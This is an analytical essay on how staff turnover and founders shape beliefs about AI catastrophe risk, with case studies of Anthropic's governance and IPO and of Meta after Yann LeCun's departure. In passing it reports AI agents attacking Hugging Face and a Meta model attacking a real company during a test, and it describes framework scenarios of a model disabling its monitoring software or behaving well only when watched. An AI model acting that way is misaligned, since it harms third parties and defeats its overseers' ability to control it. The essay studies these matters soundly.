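An imaginary laboratory shows how much departures and hiring can change a staff's mix of beliefs. Of its 100 staff, 40 are worried and put the risk of catastrophe at 20%, while the other 60 put it at 2%. In one year, half of the worried staff and a tenth of the others leave. The laboratory then hires 26 replacements, of whom only 3 are worried.

| | Staff at 20% | Staff at 2% | Average estimate | Pairs of colleagues who disagree |
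|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 60 | 9.2% | 48% |
| After the departures | 20 | 54 | 6.9% | 40% |
| After the hiring | 23 | 77 | 6.1% | 36% |

The average has fallen by a third and the staff have become more alike, although nobody has changed their mind. Departures account for about three-quarters of the fall. To get back to 40 worried staff, the laboratory would have had to hire 20 worried people among its 26 recruits, or 77%. A manager who hired worried people in their original proportion, 40%, would consider this neutral, but the average would still fall.

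If the same thing happens every year, the number of worried staff falls to about 14 after the second year and 9 after the third, and eventually settles between two and three. It settles there even if the laboratory begins with 80 worried people instead of 40.

Departures can make a group's members less alike when the people leaving come mainly from the majority. If 80 of the 100 had been worried, and half of them and a tenth of the rest had left, 40 worried people and 18 others would have remained. The share of pairs who disagree would have risen from 32% to 44%.

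Socialization, the process by which an organization changes its members' attitudes, could have produced the same table. Suppose nobody leaves or joins, but during the year 17 of the 40 worried staff come to agree with their colleagues and lower their estimates from 20% to 2%. The laboratory again has 23 people at 20% and 77 at 2%. An anonymous survey at the end of the year would give the same results in both cases.

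Members may grow more alike after they are hired. Billsberry recounts a study by the psychologist Theodore Newcomb of an American women's college with a liberal tradition, where many students from conservative families adopted liberal attitudes to win their classmates' acceptance. A new employee at a laboratory may likewise come to think as her colleagues do. This counts as individual updating if she lowers her estimate of catastrophe risk because they know things about the models that she did not. It doesn't if she lowers her estimate to be liked, or only tells them a lower number, because then she isn't responding to evidence about AI.

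### Putting hiring, persuasion and exit together

In real organizations, hiring, social influence and departures all happen at once. J. Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll simulated this on a computer in *Keeping the Faith* (1991). They gave each simulated employee a score between 0 and 1 for how fully the employee accepted the culture that management wanted. The firm could be more or less selective about its recruits. Managers and colleagues then influenced employees' scores, and employees with low scores were more likely to leave. In the simulation, the culture usually settled into a stable state, even when the firm grew quickly or had high turnover.

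A much simpler model, with invented numbers, shows why. Let M be the average score. Each year a random 20% of employees leave, and recruits with an average score of 0.5 replace them. Everyone who stays moves 30% of the way towards 1, the score that management wants. Then:

next year's average = 0.8 × (M + 0.3 × (1 − M)) + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.56M + 0.34

The average settles at 0.77, where new recruits lower it each year by as much as socialization raises it. If turnover doubles to 40%, the average settles at 0.66, because more of the staff are new. If turnover stays at 20% but the people who leave score 0.2 below the average, the average settles at 0.84. With no turnover, it would climb to 1. In this model, turnover weakens a culture because recruits score lower than the people they replace, but it weakens it less when the people who leave score below average.

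A firm's starting average hardly matters after a few years. A firm that begins at 0.2 will be at 0.74 after five years, and one that begins at 1 will be at 0.79. This limits founder imprinting. The opinions of a founder's first employees fade as people come and go, and only the hiring rules and the culture that managers promote have a lasting effect. Founders who want their view of catastrophe risk to survive therefore need to keep control of both, or pass control to people who agree with them.

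The model also leaves out all evidence from outside the firm, which is a serious omission for an AI laboratory. Even without such evidence, a culture that has been stable for years can change quickly in the model if management wants something else. If a new chief executive takes over when the average is 0.77 and begins pulling the staff towards 0, the average falls to 0.32 within three years, with the same recruits and rate of turnover.

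## How did the founders' beliefs shape Anthropic?

Founders' beliefs should be more likely to last at Anthropic than at other AI companies. Its seven founders left OpenAI because they wanted to build AI differently, and five years later all seven are still at Anthropic.

### The split from OpenAI

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president of research when he resigned in December 2020. OpenAI said that he and a handful of colleagues were planning a new project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. They founded Anthropic in 2021. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* names the seven founders as Amodei, his sister Daniela, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Some accounts also include Benjamin Mann, another colleague from OpenAI, but the company's prospectus does not list him as a founder.

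Amodei told *Fortune* in 2023 that his group had believed more strongly than most of their colleagues that AI models would keep improving as developers spent more computing power on them, and that bigger models were not enough without work on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. In 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the split from OpenAI came from a disagreement about how to develop powerful AI cautiously and honestly, and that it is more productive to pursue your own vision than to argue with someone else's. He denied the many reports that blamed the split on Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI in 2019 and the commercial products that followed, pointing out that he had helped to commercialize GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020.

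Journalists describe a more personal quarrel. Amodei clashed with Sam Altman over "safety and other issues", according to Hindustan Times' *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley*. Karen Hao's 2025 book *Empire of AI* complicates the founders' story further. In her account, Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately. He wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, while some researchers preferred to scale up gradually. Four of Anthropic's founders (Amodei, Brown, Kaplan and McCandlish) also co-wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws, which gave formulas for how language models improve with more data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

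These accounts are consistent if the founders had no objection to building powerful AI quickly but did not trust OpenAI's leaders to be in charge of it. The founders therefore started Anthropic fearing catastrophe, believing in scaling and thinking poorly of their main competitor.

The founders left OpenAI rather than staying to press for change, a choice Hirschman called exit over voice. Their departure probably affected the average belief about catastrophe risk at both companies, since OpenAI lost some of its more worried senior people and Anthropic began with them. Nobody surveyed either staff, so the size of this effect is unknown.

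### Why build something you fear?

The founders' case for building a dangerous technology rests on four premises:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI fairly soon, whether or not cautious people take part.
2. Such AI could cause a catastrophe, and a careful developer is less likely to cause one than a careless developer.
3. A careful company at the frontier can influence its rivals and governments more than an outsider can.
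4. Safety research needs frontier models, because some dangers appear only in the most capable systems.

Training those models costs a great deal, so the company must also sell products.

Anthropic set out much of this argument in *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023. It said that making AI safe might turn out to be fairly easy, hard but achievable, or essentially impossible. In the last case, Anthropic said, its job would be to gather evidence that safety methods could not prevent a catastrophe, and to raise the alarm so that the world could stop dangerous AI from being built. The argument therefore implies that Anthropic should want AI development to stop if safety proves essentially impossible, but *Core Views* did not specify what evidence would show this.

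An example with invented numbers shows when the premises support building. Suppose a careful laboratory has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it is the first to build very powerful AI. Founding it also adds a competitor, which speeds up the race and raises the risk by 3 percentage points, whichever laboratory gets there first.

| Risk if a rival is first | Careful laboratory's chance of being first | Overall risk without it | Overall risk with it |
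|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25% | 30% | 28% |
| 20% | 25% | 20% | 20.5% |
| 20% | 50% | 20% | 18% |

Founding the laboratory makes the world slightly safer if its rivals are careless, but slightly more dangerous if they are more careful than the founders thought. Even with more careful rivals, the laboratory makes the world safer if it doubles its chance of being first and its extra effort doesn't speed up the race any further. Someone who accepts the argument for founding the laboratory and then starts to doubt it can therefore make it work again by thinking worse of the rivals or by trying harder to win.

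The example leaves out safety research that Anthropic shares with its rivals and laws that it helps to pass. Both could reduce the risk whoever comes first. Amodei appealed to this kind of influence when the company listed its shares in November 2026, saying the goal was to improve the industry whether or not Anthropic was winning (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). But Anthropic had also said that "you can't do safety from second place", a remark that critics quote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi). That remark implies more racing than Amodei's stated goal does.

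### How the founders keep control

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated mission of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The law does not specify how much weight directors must give each, and only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the duty.

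Control of the company depends more on its unusual shares.

| Class of share | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| F | The seven founders, through a company called Founder LLC | 50.1% on general shareholder matters, including the other three directors |
| E | Employees | Limited matters only |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | Generally none |
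| A | The public and other investors | One vote per share |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust's trustees are independent and have no financial stake in Anthropic. They cannot dismiss Amodei directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, but they can replace most of the board. The founders decide by majority how to cast their 50.1% of the vote, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Four founders can therefore settle most of the questions that go to shareholders.

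The trust is also weaker than the table suggests. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's filing for investors, thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees' Class E votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares they have pledged to charity, so the staff who pledge the most have the most influence. This is a clever way to preserve a founding belief, because it gives power to staff who resemble the founders, who have pledged 80% of their equity.

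However, an employee can be generous without worrying about human extinction, and a trustee need not worry about it either. Anthropic wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Neil Shah, who chairs the trust, made his career in global health. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board's safety and risk committee consists of the chief executive of Novartis, a drug company, and a former White House official. Thezvi thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Ernst Abbe's statutes at Zeiss were more specific, requiring a scientific expert on the management board.

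The founders have also passed on their views directly to staff. *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job* (Albergotti, 2026) describes Amodei as a "wise professor" in the early days, when he shared his thoughts openly on Slack, the company's internal chat system, and trusted staff to keep them private. Albergotti thinks this openness survived the company's growth, but it has become riskier. In March 2026 someone leaked a memo in which Amodei attacked OpenAI and called President Trump a petty dictator, and Amodei had to apologize. By September Anthropic had about 5,300 employees, roughly 750 for each founder. Few of them can learn the founders' reasoning through the kind of conversation Abbe had when he could question one young employee for two hours a day.

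Some former employees say the company's values were hard to live by. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety research team, wrote in his resignation letter in early 2026 that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most" (Landymore, *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*). He gave few details, so it is hard to tell which pressures he meant.

### Growth and the share listing

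On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies must submit before selling shares to the public. Its shares began trading on 19 November. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Anthropic's new shareholders can't outvote the founders or the trust, although going public usually gives outside investors more control. Its commitments to suppliers constrain it more. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of just under $17 billion a quarter, so Anthropic probably has to keep growing fast to meet its commitments.

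The company could still afford to delay a model for months if its leaders thought the model unsafe. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in September, before the listing, and $69.8 billion of the commitments falls due within twelve months. Giving up its place at the frontier for several years would be much harder, but the founders' argument implies that it should do so if safety turned out to be essentially impossible.

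Anthropic's investor filing also differs in tone from Amodei's public statements. Thezvi reports that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats slowing down as something the whole industry must do together. He also describes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, as the core of the business plan. However, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment for as long as necessary to be confident that the systems were safe, and said Anthropic would not give in to business or political pressure. Lawyers had good reason to keep such an open-ended promise out of the filing, so the difference doesn't prove that he was insincere.

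Costly decisions are better evidence than either document. That autumn Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, listed ways in which Anthropic seemed to have departed from its original purpose, including huge purchases of computing power, heavy spending on automating AI research, and a new version of its safety policy that dropped unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions, such as delaying a model called Mythos, refusing to sell to Chinese companies and fighting the Pentagon over military use of its models. Thezvi agrees that these were costly, but thinks other considerations compelled Anthropic to make several of them.

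Both lists can be accurate. The founders argued for both making sacrifices for safety and staying at the frontier, so a company that followed their argument faithfully would produce examples of each. It is harder to tell which takes priority when the two conflict, but Calvin's example of the safety policy suggests that staying at the frontier has become more important to Anthropic.

### Did the founders help to create the race?

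One objection to the first premise, that powerful AI is coming anyway, is that Anthropic's founders did much of the work that made it true. Hao argues that no other company put comparable sums into scaling language models until after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Google had invented the transformer, the design these models use, but its executives turned down a proposal from Jeff Dean, its head of research, to pool computing power for one giant model. On this view, the race might have started years later if Amodei and his colleagues had refused to build GPT-3.

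The founders probably brought the race forward, though it is hard to say by how much. Others were already moving in the same direction. Google had trained a language model with 11 billion parameters in 2019, and Microsoft one with 17 billion in early 2020. But GPT-3 had 175 billion, about ten times as many as Microsoft's model.

The objection counts more against the founders' judgement than against their decision to start Anthropic. By 2021 they had published the scaling laws and GPT-3 existed, so powerful AI could have been coming with or without them, even if that had not been true in 2018. The objection does suggest that people who believe a technology is inevitable should count their own work among the causes.

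Other critics say Anthropic makes it respectable for everyone to race to build AI. The AI safety commentator Liron Shapira accepts that its staff are sincerely worried, but argues that "if they're building AI, that makes it okay for anybody to build AI" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Rob Miles, who was debating him, thought Anthropic was well placed to work on safety but said it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence.

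David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made nearly the opposite complaint. He accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of spreading fear to win regulations that favour the company. Albergotti judges that Clark and Amodei are sincere, and their history partly supports him, since they worried about AI before they had a company to protect. They could still benefit from the rules they ask for, even if they are sincere.

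### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh accepted the founders' argument when he worked at Anthropic but later lost confidence in it. He joined in October 2024, worked on training models to operate computers and went on to lead an internal research infrastructure team. He left around the end of August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, published on 26 November and updated on 1 December, Zarkesh (2026) says he resigned partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it.

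Zarkesh thinks the founders sincerely believed that people who understood the dangers of AI should be the ones developing it, and that the company selects altruistic staff. He objects that this belief makes it easier for staff to excuse compromises on safety, because if Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, keeping it ahead looks altruistic. He says the company was at first unsure whether to work on making AI more capable at all, then decided to stay near the frontier without speeding up its advance, and eventually came to think it desirable to push towards recursive self-improvement.

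Zarkesh also describes an incentive to distrust competitors. Anthropic justifies its speed partly by saying that others cannot be trusted to lead, so a kinder opinion of OpenAI would weaken the case for Anthropic's work. In the invented example above, founding the careful laboratory likewise stops being worthwhile when the risk from rivals falls from 30% to 20%. Zarkesh says the possibility that he had made the world worse deeply unsettled him, and that he recognized the extent of his motivated reasoning only after he left.

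The former Anthropic researcher thinks the practical danger is that Anthropic will reject a workable agreement to slow down. He praises OpenAI for publishing its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text and are normally kept secret by laboratories, and calls this an olive branch. He acknowledges that these losses are only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is and that OpenAI may favour a measure that suits it. According to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026), he also criticizes Amodei for referring to the disclosure dismissively and calls his own earlier attitude to Altman "far too cynical". The article includes no reply from Anthropic.

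Zarkesh credits Anthropic with publishing useful safety research and letting outside evaluators work inside the company. It has also delayed its next large training run and moved many researchers from improving models to making them safer. These are large sacrifices, and they count against the strongest version of his argument, that the company finds a reason to race whatever happens.

His account is valuable because he describes his own reasoning, but it is only one person's, and his change of mind has two possible explanations. Living among people who shared his assumptions may have kept him from seeing the flaws in those assumptions. But after he left, he had hundreds of conversations with employees of other laboratories, people in AI safety and journalists, and he may have absorbed their assumptions instead, just as new employees can absorb a company's.

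### Imprint or the same people?

Anthropic's outlook in 2026 clearly owes a lot to its founders, though whether this is founder imprinting is much less clear. Conditions have changed since the founding, as a small research group has become a listed company with a market value of around $2 trillion. But the founders are still in charge, and they could be continually renewing the company's beliefs through what they say and whom they promote.

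The Stanford researchers could compare a founder's influence with that of a later chief executive, but Anthropic has never replaced Amodei. Most of the company's continuity could therefore come from his presence, even if the organization has absorbed none of his beliefs.

If Zarkesh's history is right, Anthropic moved from doubts about capabilities research to embracing self-improving AI while the same seven founders ran it, so their presence has not preserved their original plan. They kept their argument but changed what they used it to justify, much as the social venture that De Cuyper and colleagues studied kept its founding idea while altering its purpose. Founders may even find such changes easier to make than their successors would, because few employees are in a position to tell Amodei that he has misunderstood the mission when he says it now requires a faster pace.

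Comparing employees could help separate the two explanations before anyone leaves. If recent recruits who rarely deal with the founders defend costly safety decisions as firmly as employees who work with them daily, the belief has probably spread through the organization. Researchers would also need to know what the recruits believed before they joined, since Anthropic may hire people who already agree.

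A clearer test will come when the founders leave. Once most of them have left and their Class F share has lapsed, Anthropic will divide its board into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to KSL. About a third of the seats will be up for election each year, so anyone trying to take over the board would normally need two elections to win a majority. These rules would slow down a hostile investor, but they could not stop trustees and directors from gradually changing their minds about how dangerous AI is.

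## What did Yann LeCun's scepticism do at Meta, and did it survive his departure?

Meta, unlike Anthropic, has lost one of the people who shaped its AI research. Yann LeCun set up Facebook AI Research (FAIR) in 2013 and became perhaps the best-known scientist to dismiss the idea that AI could wipe out humanity. He left in late 2025, so outsiders can compare what Meta said and did before and after. But LeCun founded only the laboratory, and Mark Zuckerberg, who founded the company, still controls it.

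### LeCun's arguments

LeCun's first argument is that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. They learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text, and he thinks text contains too little information about the physical world. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about fifty times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models were trained on.

LeCun has also argued that language models' errors build up. If each word has a 0.1% chance of sending the answer wrong, and the model can never recover, a 1,000-word answer has a 37% chance of staying right (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) and a 10,000-word answer has almost none. The calculation doesn't hold if models can notice and correct their mistakes, as models that finish long programming tasks evidently do to some extent.

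LeCun has not softened this view since leaving Meta. In June 2026 he complained that Silicon Valley had become "LLM-pilled", meaning too sure that larger language models would produce human-like intelligence, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). In September he told students in Paris that these models were too limited to lead to such intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026).

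Even if LeCun is right about the weaknesses of language models, they only postpone the danger. His new company, AMI Labs, is building AI that predicts the consequences of its actions and plans ahead, and he hopes it can go "perhaps all the way to human intelligence". If the company succeeds, the weaknesses of language models will no longer be a reason to worry less.

LeCun answers that people will design the goals of such machines. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* describes a machine with a module that scores how bad each predicted outcome would be. The machine predicts the results of different actions and chooses those that score as least bad, and it cannot alter the module by learning. LeCun told *Time* in 2024 that intelligence does not bring a wish to take control, pointing out that the cleverest people seldom want to dominate everyone else.

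The usual objection, known as instrumental convergence, is that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to resist being switched off. LeCun would add guardrails to the module, such as a heavy penalty for resisting. That could work for any misbehaviour that the designers foresee and can define.

LeCun's argument about designed goals does not apply to the models Meta has released. Llama and its successor, Muse, are language models whose behaviour comes from training on vast amounts of data, and they have no separate module in which an engineer could set their goals. LeCun therefore has to defend today's models by arguing that they are weak and that engineers can fix what goes wrong.

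LeCun compared worrying about superhuman AI in 2024 to demanding in 1925 that engineers work out how to control jet airliners. Engineers made airliners safe by building them, watching them fail and improving the design. He sees the incidents of 2026 the same way. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he says he is not worried "at all" about extinction and calls incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "totally preventable". He blames badly designed sandboxes, the isolated computer systems in which developers test their models.

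LeCun may well be right about the sandboxes, but it is not very comforting that one of the world's richest AI companies failed to prevent something preventable. His comparison with airliners also depends on people being able to survive each failure and learn from it, which people who fear extinction doubt. The Hugging Face attack alarmed the laboratory leader whom Pariser heard in Berkeley, but if LeCun sees it as an ordinary engineering fault, it gives him no reason to raise his estimate.

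### What did Meta do while he was there?

Three of Meta's policies fitted LeCun's opinions. The best known was to release the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of its Llama models, so that anyone could run and modify the models. A company cannot recall weights once people have copied them, so releasing them makes most sense if, like LeCun, you think the models are not very dangerous. He campaigned for open release and warned that a few companies might otherwise control everyone's access to AI.

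Zuckerberg had commercial reasons to do the same. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), he explained that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away cost Meta less than it would cost its rivals. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's AI the way Meta's apps depended on Apple's phones. His commitment was more conditional than LeCun's, since he had said a few months earlier that he might stop releasing weights if a model became too capable to release responsibly.

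Meta and LeCun also opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophes. OpenAI opposed it too, even though Sam Altman had signed the statement on extinction risk the year before. Companies often oppose regulation whatever their leaders believe about catastrophe risk.

The closest match to LeCun's views was the Frontier AI Framework that Meta (2025) published in February 2025. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published rules on which safeguards it applies as its models become more dangerous. Meta's covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Much as LeCun might have, Meta explained that it preferred to concentrate on these urgent dangers rather than on "theoretical risks" that its actual technology might never present. Its list of catastrophes did not include people losing control of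 an AI system.

Even this document was only partly Meta's own idea. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025) points out that the company had promised governments at a Seoul summit in May 2024 that it would set thresholds for intolerable risks. That promise explains why Meta published a framework, but not why the framework left out loss of control, which is where LeCun's influence is most plausible.

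### LeCun's imprint or Zuckerberg's?

LeCun had less power at Meta than his fame suggested. He could influence whom FAIR hired and what the public heard, but he did not decide which models Meta would build or sell. He stopped managing FAIR in 2018, when he became chief AI scientist, and a separate product group took over the Llama models after the first version.

Zuckerberg was also a sceptic from early on. *The New York Times* reported in 2018 that he had invited Elon Musk to dinner in November 2014, and that he and several colleagues, including LeCun, had tried and failed to persuade Musk that he was wrong to fear AI. In 2017 Zuckerberg publicly called people who predicted an AI doomsday irresponsible. LeCun had worked for Zuckerberg for less than a year when the dinner took place. He may have convinced Zuckerberg, or Zuckerberg may have hired somebody whose outlook he already liked, which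 Schneider would have called selection.

Zuckerberg's arguments since LeCun left are a better clue, because he reaches many of LeCun's conclusions from nearly opposite premises. In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg predicts that people will be using superintelligence within a few years, while LeCun thinks the technology Meta is using cannot produce it. Zuckerberg also accepts that AI systems may come to improve themselves and pursue their own goals. Yet both men want open models, think the industry talks too much about doom and see concentrated power as a great danger.

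Meta still opposed slowing down after it adopted the opposite of LeCun's scientific view, which suggests that its opposition had not rested on that view. Zuckerberg found new reasons for it and connects them to Facebook's founding, writing that Meta has always tried to put power in people's hands. This seems to reflect either the founder's lasting influence on the company or simply the fact that he still runs it.

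### A new laboratory

Meta changed direction in the summer of 2025, after Llama 4 disappointed developers. Zuckerberg created Meta Superintelligence Labs and put it under Alexandr Wang, whom he had hired as chief AI officer in a deal with Wang's company, Scale AI. Seven of the eleven researchers Zuckerberg introduced to staff at the launch came from OpenAI. FAIR became part of the new organization, and LeCun began reporting to Wang. In October, Meta cut about 600 jobs in the division, some at FAIR.

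Wang's published views were quite unlike LeCun's. In March 2025 he had co-written *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety had organized the 2023 statement on extinction. The paper warned that a project to automate AI research could escape human control. Nobody has published what the other recruits thought about catastrophe, and people who leave OpenAI for a very large pay offer from Meta may not share the typical views of OpenAI staff.

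LeCun, Meta's most famous sceptic about catastrophe, left because of a disagreement over what kind of AI to build, not because anyone objected to his views on extinction. He told an audience in June 2026 that AMI Labs began as a project inside FAIR with Zuckerberg's support, but that conditions became less favourable when Meta concentrated on catching up with its competitors. In *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, Dina (2026) also connects his departure with his wish to build other kinds of AI and his view that language models are a dead end.

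LeCun's departure alone hardly changed the average estimate of catastrophe risk at Meta. If a laboratory has 1,000 people whose estimates average 5%, and one person at 0.01% leaves, the average rises to 5.005%. The effect could be larger if FAIR researchers who agreed with him also left or lost their jobs. His new company, AMI Labs, has hired people from Meta, and its chief executive, Alex LeBrun, used to head engineering at FAIR.

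Meta's language had begun to change before LeCun left. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns", and he no longer promised that Meta would release its strongest models openly, as Fortune (2025) reported. LeCun was still chief AI scientist then, so his departure can't have caused the change, although the reorganization may have caused both.

Meta released Muse Spark, the new laboratory's first model, in April 2026. It had spent nine months rebuilding its methods for training AI, according to Fortune (2026). Meta did not release the model's weights, a decision that *Life After Llama* connects with the company's plans for its own products and its attempt to win business customers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A company that sells access to a model has a good reason to keep the weights private, whether or not it has become more worried about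 safety.

### The second framework

Around the launch, Meta replaced its framework with what Meta called a "more rigorous version". The table compares the two.

| | Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Advanced AI Scaling Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
| What makes a model "critical" | It would uniquely enable a route to catastrophe, and Meta cannot reduce the risk | The same, or further development could substantially contribute to such a route |
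| Response to a critical model | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
| Response to a high-risk model | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Who approves release | A leadership team | The chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk |

The new section on loss of control is a large change, because Meta had nothing of the kind on its list a year earlier. *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an important AI system, and have no feasible way to recover that ability. Meta assumes that a catastrophe would eventually follow. Its scenarios include an AI system that disables the software monitoring it, and one that behaves well only when it can tell that somebody is watching.

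The responses look weaker, though less so than their labels suggest. Under the old rules, Meta could resume work on a critical model once it found adequate safeguards. Under the new ones, it may continue only if the risk is "within acceptable levels", and the definition of a critical model is broader. But Meta decides what is acceptable, and the new rules no longer include a plain instruction to stop.

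California law could explain much of this. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework, and it lists a model evading its developer's control as one source of catastrophic risk. It also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report to the state on models they use internally, and Meta's new framework has provisions on both. Lawyers could have asked for these additions even if nobody at Meta had changed their mind.

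The change seems to have gone beyond the document. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model* reports that Meta tested Muse Spark with PropensityBench, a set of simulated high-stakes situations that the university's researchers developed with Scale AI. The new laboratory also has a preparedness, red-teaming and alignment team, which helped write the July 2026 evaluation report on the next version, Muse Spark 1.1. Some people at Meta are now employed to look for the dangers that the company once called theoretical. They may already have been worried about those dangers when Meta hired them, in which case the laboratory changed without anyone changing their mind.

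### Zuckerberg's theory of safety

Zuckerberg had called doomsday talk irresponsible, but his August essay has a section on existential risk. He treats the danger as a problem of power. He argues that a single superintelligence could not serve everybody, because people want different things, so he proposes giving everyone their own AI agent. The agents would compete and restrain one another, as people and companies do in a market. On this view, the most dangerous course is for a laboratory to build a powerful model and keep it to itself.

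Zuckerberg sees that self-improving AI could upset the balance. A system that started with 1% of the world's computing power and learned to get a hundred times as much out of each chip would have the equivalent of 100%, against 99% for everyone else combined. He proposes that laboratories and cloud companies devote most of their computing to ordinary users and only a minority to self-improvement.

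The same arithmetic undermines the remedy. If the companies give 90% of their computing power to users and 10% to self-improvement, a hundredfold gain leaves the self-improving systems with about eleven times as much effective computing power as all the users. The balance would last only if users' agents received each improvement almost immediately, and those agents would then depend on methods that the self-improving systems invented.

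Zuckerberg also argues that once billions of people trust and scrutinize their agents, developers will have solved the problem of aligning AI with individuals' interests. But Meta's framework describes a model that behaves well only while someone is monitoring it. Such a model could win a lot of trust before it did anything wrong.

Critics objected mainly that Zuckerberg had redefined safety. Platformer accused him of making it a question of who has AI, when the more basic question is whether anyone can control it. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Fortune (2026) that Meta's path would lead to "human replacement and disempowerment" and asked governments to arrange a pause.

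The essay's proposal for board oversight is harder to dismiss. Zuckerberg wrote that no single person, himself included, should decide how to deploy superintelligence, and promised that Meta's independent directors would approve its safety criteria and check each release against them. If the directors use this power, it will constrain Wang and his colleagues, but it will constrain Zuckerberg less because he holds a majority of the shareholder votes and can replace directors who oppose him.

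### The intrusion and the call for a slowdown

Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 attacked a real company during a test by Irregular, a security firm, in an incident that became public in August 2026, according to Punto Informatico's *Mark Zuckerberg*. On 9 July, Meta (2026) had rated the model "high risk" before safeguards but "moderate or lower" for loss of control.

The attack does not prove that the rating was wrong. A model can attack the wrong target because someone set up the test badly, without trying to escape control, and LeCun would probably explain the attack this way. To judge the loss-of-control risk, an investigator would want to know whether the model had any sign that the target was real, and what it did next. Still, the incident is evidence against the view that only laboratories full of alarmed people have such accidents.

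After LeCun left, Zuckerberg was no more willing to slow down with other laboratories. When Dario Amodei called for the industry to pace itself in September, Zuckerberg replied that every laboratory already had the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe speed. He said Meta had delayed Muse by several months for safety work without first asking its rivals to do the same. He added that Meta spent most of its computing power serving users, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

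A delay of several months is a significant sacrifice, if safety was the main reason for it. In August Zuckerberg had warned that any policy slowing American releases by even one month could endanger the country's lead. The delay and the warning are consistent if his objection is to others deciding when Meta should wait. Both also suit a company behind its rivals, since an agreement to slow down could have kept Meta behind.

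In October, Meta released two models called Muse Wonder, which Zuckerberg said had reached the frontier, and he again rejected a coordinated slowdown (Forlini, 2026, *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*). Meta planned to spend $145 billion on computing and other capital projects in 2026, about double the previous year's figure, and needs paying customers to justify it. Zuckerberg rejected a slowdown both when Meta was behind and when he said it had caught up, so Meta's standing against its competitors cannot fully explain his position.

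### What changed?

Meta's official language changed most. Within about a year, loss of control went from being absent to being one of three catastrophic dangers in its framework. New leaders, new laws and more capable models all pushed in this direction at about the same time, and the documents don't show how much each contributed. Meta's policy on open weights followed business needs more closely than any theory of risk. It closed its best models when it began trying to sell them, and in August 2026 Zuckerberg promised to release "some" open models again.

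Zuckerberg's beliefs seem to have changed less. He now discusses existential risk at length and accepts that AI could escape human control, so he has probably revised some of his opinions, but he has not published a probability of catastrophe. He still thinks Meta should build quickly and distribute widely, even though the company has changed its chief scientist and completely changed its view of language models.

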